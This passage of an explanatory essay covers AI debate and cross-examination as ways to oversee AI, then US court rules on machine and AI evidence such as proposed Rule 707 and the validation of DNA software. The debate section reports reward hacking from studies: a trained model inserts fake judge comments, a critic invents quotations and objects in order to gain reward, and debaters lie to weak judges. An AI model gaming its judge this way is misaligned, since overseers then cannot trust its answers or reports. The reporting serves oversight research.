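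Irving and colleagues generalize this with a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle every problem in PSPACE by judging debates. Experts believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, which the same judge can settle by checking single answers.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of an image named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the program sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the program sided with the honest debater 74.4% of the time, so much of the benefit came from stopping the liar from changing its answer. Lincoln held the witness to his story in the same way when he had him repeat the claim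 about moonlight.

### When only the debaters have read the text

In the most successful experiments with language models, the debaters have read something that the judge hasn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a science-fiction story and a question about it, and told them to defend different answers. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if the words appeared there. In a comparison setup called *consultancy*, some judges questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

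| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People's confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. In debates where they could not question the debaters, people were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting people question the debaters did not make their verdicts more accurate. When they chose wrongly, it was most often because the model defending the right answer had made a weak case, usually with badly chosen quotations.

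Much of this depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. The debaters' skill also matters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites earlier experiments on the same kind of question in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help. Its own longer debates worked with skilled human debaters but failed when GPT-4 replaced them.

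### When the judge lacks the skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, mostly using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. When the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, the judge usually did better with a debate than alone. When nothing was hidden, as with maths and science questions, debate helped a little or not at all. A patient who has read the same medical papers as a chatbot is in the second situation, and may still not know whether its advice is right. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

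In a fairer comparison, the models chose which answer to defend. Judges tended to believe a lone consultant whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant had an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

Debate has produced clearer gains with newer models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

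In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after hearing from the critic. When one of these judges worked without a critic, reviewers found independent checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 16% to 31%, and the judge instead treated the criticism as testimony to summarize. Nearly all the benefit in the successful pairings came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

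*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%.

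That is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged the debates, and guessing would give 50%, so a final score of 57.6% could be luck. People who start below 50% would also improve if a debate merely left them guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the confident ones, gave 65.3%, but having people discuss the debate first made no difference.

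Models that judged the same debates had mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were too large to explain by chance. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate and could be misled by it. Gemma, the smallest, ended up no more accurate than random guessing.

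### One model questions another

One model can cross-examine another without arguing an opposing case. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one model, the examiner, question another about a claim the other had made. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for several rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct.

In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is and whether Hera is connected with marriage. The model replies that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage. After a further question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the original claim.

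On four sets of factual questions, the examiner caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" exposed only 18% to 36% of its false claims. Based on the published figures for ChatGPT, true claims survived the examination roughly four to five times as often as false ones. In the earlier tests of ten models, the models kept correct answers after "Are you sure?" only about 1.18 times as often as incorrect ones.

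Cross-examination depends on the examined model contradicting itself. Models often did so in 2023, but a newer one might keep a false story consistent. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by comparing each passage of an answer with what other models write. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists cross-examination alongside methods that search the web for evidence. A search can catch a mistake that all the models share.

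*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which one debater, Bob, may question a copy of the other, Alice, from two moves earlier. A lawyer can't do this with a human witness. The copy hasn't seen what Bob said since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

### Whether persuasion outruns honesty

Training models for human approval has made them more misleading, so training them to win arguments may sound worse. Supporters of debate reply that a debater who uses tricks faces an opponent who gains by exposing them. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. When they selected the most persuasive of several arguments a model had written, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, where one model argues without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect on a wider range of questions.

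Those experiments selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers did this and its accuracy was falling. When the model also had to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near the peak. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

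The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because, on questions without an answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had started to fall and it was time to stop.

The critic, however, did not become honest. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object instead because that brought more reward. Against an even weaker judge, it made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless rules restrain them. An opponent therefore provides some protection against misleading arguments, but it also has a reason to mislead.

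### Mistakes that neither side exposes

Two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, and even rival companies' models have correlated errors. A debater assigned the true answer can't defend it with a fact it never learned. Elasky and colleagues found that their critic models erred mostly by approving wrong solutions, rather than by inventing objections.

A critic from another developer might notice more, but Irving and colleagues want the debaters evenly matched, because a much stronger debater could tell lies the other can't refute. Using different models as judges avoids that problem. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6%). In groups of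 different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% versus 11.1%).

Some mistakes take too much work to find. In the game about prime numbers, Bob always knows which half of the range to pick. But suppose Alice presents an argument of 1,000 steps and Bob can tell that the conclusion is false, though he can't find the faulty step. If he picks one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Alice may not know where the fault is either. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, and researchers call such cases *obfuscated arguments*.

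Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater win by showing that the question can't be settled within the limits of the debate. This would protect the judge from a false conclusion, but if debaters can win this way too easily, debates will never settle anything. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed that Bob should estimate how likely each step is to be right, rather than have to find the faulty one. Their case is mathematical and rests on assumptions that real arguments may not meet.

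### What a courtroom adds

Irving and colleagues think legal argument is a useful comparison because experts in court explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. They also think debate has an advantage over legal argument, because Alice is free to agree with Bob, while a lawyer has to argue the client's side.

Courts also benefit from opponents who have their own reasons to find errors. Avianca stood to lose money if the invented cases went unnoticed, and it would have had that interest in any trial. A model's only stake in a debate is its reward during training. Under the original proposal, developers would normally stop running debates after training, so a user would get an answer with no opponent there to challenge it.

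Parties to a lawsuit can also demand documents from each other and look up the originals. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker did something similar for a single short story, but no such tool covers everything a chatbot has learned from its training text. A trial judge can exclude evidence, order a witness to answer and fine a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist. The maths experiment similarly imposed a word limit, but no rule stopped the critic from inventing quotations, and the weakened judge often believed the critic.

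A chatbot user can set up a simple version of this cross-examination by asking another company's model, in a new conversation, whether the chatbot's answer is right. Going by Elasky and colleagues' results, one critique is probably enough. The request should leave the model free to approve the answer, because a critic that always objects gives no information. The user still has to check any objections.

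## How courts test machine evidence that cannot be cross-examined

An opponent who finds a serious flaw in expert evidence can ask the judge to keep it from the jury. Since 1923, American judges have had a test for deciding when to exclude scientific evidence. Prosecutors already use software to link suspects to DNA on a weapon or a face on a security camera, so judges now have to decide how far their tests work for machines, which can't take an oath or answer a lawyer's questions.

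### From general acceptance to error rates

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie detector test, which measured changes in his blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court held that a scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that this one had not. The *Frye* test is practical because a judge who can't assess a method can still find out whether specialists accept it, but the answer can depend on which specialists are chosen. Forensic dentists long accepted that they could identify a biter from marks on skin, although scientists in other fields saw little evidence that anyone could.

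The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the lower courts had excluded their experts because specialists did not generally accept the experts' methods. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the method itself and suggested several things to consider:

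- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether specialists generally accept it.

General acceptance used to be the whole test, but it became one of several factors, along with a method's track record. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of *Frye*.

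Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the requirements for all expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains why the rule changed in 2023. Many courts had let experts testify without properly checking these requirements, and had left the jury to decide how much any weakness mattered. The amended rule makes clear that the side offering an expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The judge is also a novice, but can read the studies and hold a hearing before the jury hears the testimony.

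### Why the hearsay rule misses machines

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Suppose a woman tells a police officer that she saw the defendant run from a burning shop. The officer normally can't repeat this to the jury. The woman has to testify herself so that the defence can question her about what she saw.

Under the federal rules of evidence, only a person can make a statement, so a machine's output isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man denied being on the US side of the Mexican border when agents arrested him. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the GPS coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically.

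This causes little trouble when the output is a marker on a map, since anyone can check the coordinates, but it is harder to accept when the output is a judgement. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer could be allowed to repeat ChatGPT's opinion but not an eyewitness's.

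Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI. Courts could still admit some AI statements under the hearsay rule's many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable, and Bellin considers these exceptions well suited to deciding which AI statements to admit. But some of them depend on human psychology. Courts admit what people blurt out after an accident because they have had little time to invent a lie, and they admit some damaging confessions because people seldom make them falsely. Neither reason applies to a language model. The exception for routine business records may suit AI better, since it rests on regular procedures that a court can examine.

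According to its chair, Furman, the federal committee that drafts evidence rules thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit for AI evidence, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and a court can't cross-examine an AI process. The committee thinks the dangers of AI evidence resemble those of an unreliable expert.

### Roth's safeguards

Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2017) that jurors sometimes have to decide whether to believe a machine, much as they do with a witness. The machine may be wrong because a programmer made a false assumption or a coding error, an operator typed in the wrong data, or a sensor wore out. Questioning the person who ran the machine will reveal only some of these problems, so Roth proposed safeguards for the rest.

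Several safeguards apply before a trial. The law can control how people design, maintain and operate a machine, as many states do with breathalyzers. The opposing side's experts can also get access to the machine to try their own inputs, look at earlier outputs and sometimes read the source code. A judge can then decide whether the machine is reliable enough for a jury to hear its results.

At trial, lawyers could call the programmer as a witness or show that the machine had given inconsistent results. Judges could warn jurors about the machine's weaknesses and, for some kinds of machine evidence, require other evidence before a conviction.

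Trying new inputs is the same method as changing one fact in a question to a chatbot. But it requires access to the system, which a company that sells forensic software may refuse.

### Proposed Rule 707

When a human expert relies on AI, Rule 702 applies and a lawyer can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write a report. Which rule applies is less clear when there is no expert. A police technician may run facial recognition software and present a match without knowing how the software works. Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, but the technician isn't offering an expert opinion.

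The committee drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap. Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* reports that the draft went out for public comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness presented it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

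The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman counts three that supported the rule as it stood, 27 that wanted changes and 27 that opposed it.

Many objected to the term "machine-generated evidence." WLF (2026) points out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her term would exclude a plain copy of a phone's contents but include software's conclusion about which of the owner's contacts mattered most.

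Other critics thought the rule unnecessary. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with a speculative future problem. One witness searched case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence without experts. Both may be right, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and leave no ruling that a search could find.

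Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage parties to use AI without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", and her argument was stronger. Under the existing rules, a judge could let a technician present an AI system's conclusion without any check under Rule 702, so even a weak version of Rule 707 would add a protection.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It agreed on a redraft to study further, which differs from the published text in several ways:

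| | Text of August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps |
| Proof of reliability | Must meet Rule 702's requirements, but no particular kind of proof | Ordinarily an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
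| Warning to the other side | Not in the rule's text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond |

The redraft uses a federal statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The Justice Department still preferred no rule, and worried that many technologies routinely used in court combine AI with other methods.

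The committee met again in Boston on October 15, 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting began with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers. Deepfakes raise the question of whether a recording is authentic, while Rule 707 is about whether an openly acknowledged AI output is correct. Shira Anderson, an OpenAI lawyer on the panel, did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future.

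The prospects for Rule 707 look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* reports that the parent committee, which must approve a draft before it goes out for comment, next meets on January 5, 2027. Even in May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* said the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's rules committee expected to have its own text in November.

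### What a validation study can prove

The redraft's "other proof" could include a *validation study*, which measures a method's error rate by testing it on cases with known answers. DNA software shows what such a study can and can't establish.

A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, sometimes in tiny amounts. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare the mixture with a suspect's DNA and report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture divided by its probability if an unrelated person did instead. These programs are statistical software rather than language models, but they pose the same problem for a court because nobody can check their answers by hand.

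To validate a program, a lab mixes DNA from volunteers, so it knows who contributed to each sample. It then runs the program on contributors and non-contributors and counts the mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that it makes 200 mixtures and compares each with 50 people who did not contribute, for 10,000 comparisons in all. If the program gives four of them a ratio of 1,000 or more, then:

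false match rate = 4 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04%

If the comparisons are independent, we can be 95% confident that the true false match rate is at most about 0.09%. The lab also has to count contributors the program failed to link to a mixture, since a program that never reported a match would have a false match rate of zero.

The study can also check whether the program exaggerates. Results with a ratio of 1,000 or more should be at least 1,000 times as common among contributors as among non-contributors. They can't occur in more than 100% of contributors, so they should occur in at most 0.1% of non-contributors:

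share of non-contributors with a ratio of *x* or more ≤ 1 ÷ *x*

The invented program passes this check at 1,000. Ratios in real cases can be far larger. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), about a man charged with illegally possessing a gun, STRmix reported a ratio of about 49 million. To show directly that false matches this strong occur no more than once in 49 million comparisons, a study would need about 147 million comparisons with no such match. Large ratios therefore depend on the program's statistical model, and a validation study can support the model only by checking smaller ratios.

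The error rate also depends on whether inconclusive answers are counted. In a study at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, firearms examiners compared cartridge cases from different guns 2,178 times. They wrongly declared a match 22 times, correctly ruled one out 1,421 times and called the other 735 inconclusive. The false match rate is 1% if we count all the comparisons, but 1.5% if we leave out the inconclusive ones. The higher figure is more useful to a jury, which normally hears from an examiner who has reached a conclusion. The same choice arises with any AI system that can decline to answer.

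### What the president's advisers required

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, used the higher figure. It also separated two questions that courts often treat as one. A method has *foundational validity* if studies show that it gives repeatable and accurate results at a known error rate. It has *validity as applied* if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand.

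The council wanted studies with many samples of known origin that resemble those in real cases. The examiners should not know the right answers, the people running the study should have no stake in the outcome, and other scientists should be able to see the data. It also wanted more than one such study. It judged that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because only the Ames study had a suitable design.

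The council judged that studies supported the use of DNA software only for mixtures of DNA from no more than three people, where the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. It also wanted evaluations by several groups independent of the developers. The council's conclusions did not bind judges, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit.

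In response, Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues combined STRmix tests from 31 labs in 2018, covering 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three or more people. The program's ratios became less decisive when a person had contributed little DNA or the mixture contained more people, as they should. But STRmix's own developers led the work, so it lacked the independence the council had asked for. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable such methods were.

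In *Gissantaner*, the mixture came from three people, which was within the council's range, but STRmix linked only 7% of it to the defendant. The trial judge excluded the result. The appeals court reversed, citing more than 50 peer-reviewed articles on STRmix and its wide use in labs. These are reasonable evidence about the program in general but weaker evidence about a 7% share, because a program that works well on large contributions may do worse on small ones.

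### Disputes over source code

Defendants have often asked to see the source code of the software that incriminates them. Developers reply that the code is a trade secret and that validation studies make reading it unnecessary. A Pennsylvania appeals court accepted the validation argument for TrueAllele in 2012, and a California court protected the same program as a trade secret in 2015.

The best evidence against the developers comes from New York City's crime lab, which wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to give its code to the defence in a gun case. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a step that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation. The lab had added this step after the original validation study and had not described it in its publications. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence in that case.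 The lab defended the program, which it had by then replaced with STRmix. Caproni now sits on the committee considering Rule 707.

Reading the code revealed that the published error rates described an earlier version of the program. A new validation study might have measured the effect of the added step without anyone reading the code, but nobody outside the lab could have asked for one because they didn't know the program had changed.

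STRmix has had errors too. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding mistake had affected its results in 60 criminal cases. A validation study can miss a rare mistake of this kind if none of the test mixtures triggers it.

In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett*, with restrictions to protect the company's secrets. The developer had said that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. That estimate suggests that access alone doesn't make a program understandable, though Adams didn't need to understand every line to notice an undisclosed step.

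Reading the code would help much less with a language model, because no expert can read the model's weights as a list of steps. Letting the other side test the exact version used with its own questions would help more.

Comparing programs' results can also expose a problem. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, STRmix's result supported the prosecution, while TrueAllele's analysis of the same DNA data was inconclusive. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the lab had not done its own validation of the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

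### Whether tests can replace an expert

The committee considered three versions of the redraft. The strictest would require an expert at trial. Another would require an expert only to persuade the judge that the evidence is reliable. The third, which members preferred, makes an exception to that requirement.

Supporters of a strict requirement want a person whom the other side can question. A study doesn't show whether its test cases resemble the case in court, and a judge may not know enough to notice when they don't. Developers also run many of the studies and can choose which to publish.

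Opponents think an expert may add little when good tests exist. Nobody can explain how some AI systems reach their results, so an expert's account might be only a plausible story. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Commenters also told the committee that AI might one day validate itself, which would make a strict requirement outdated.

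The DNA cases suggest that a study can replace an explanation of how a machine works, but someone must still explain why the study applies. The important question in *Gissantaner* was whether the tests covered a 7% share of the DNA, and in New York it was whether they covered the current version of the program. Someone has to know enough to ask these questions, though not necessarily a witness the jury sees. Roth assumed that under the preferred version an expert could sometimes give evidence in writing.

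The redraft comes close to this position. Its explanatory note, which Furman includes in full, anticipates that a party will ordinarily be unable to prove reliability without an expert, but allows for "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs.

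A police officer's report of what ChatGPT concluded would almost certainly fail that standard. No study has measured how often ChatGPT names the right culprit from a case file, and the officer may be unable to reproduce the answer.

### The cues courts keep, replace and drop

Error rates matter more for machines than for most human experts, whose individual records courts seldom have. Under the redraft's note, judges would consider whether testers had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. Courts also still consider general acceptance, as the appeals court did when it relied on STRmix's wide use. However, many labs may have adopted a program for the same reasons and without testing it much themselves.

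Courts consider how a system was developed and evaluated, much as they would consider a human expert's credentials. A judge would look at whether the training data represented people like those in the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. For instance, facial recognition software trained mostly on pictures of one ethnic group might provide unreliable evidence against a member of another.

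Several measures together replace cross-examination. The other side gets notice and information about the system, and can bring in its own expert or data. The note also suggests challenging an AI output by showing that the system contradicted itself, as lawyers can already do with an absent person whose hearsay a court has admitted. Furman's committee accepts that these measures may not fully make up for the loss, so the note encourages judges to tell jurors that machine evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

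When evidence comes from a machine, the oath and the threat of perjury apply only to the people who present its output. Demeanor should play no part, since software has none, but jurors may still judge the machine by the manner of the expert who explains it. That expert can be honest even when the program's answer is wrong.
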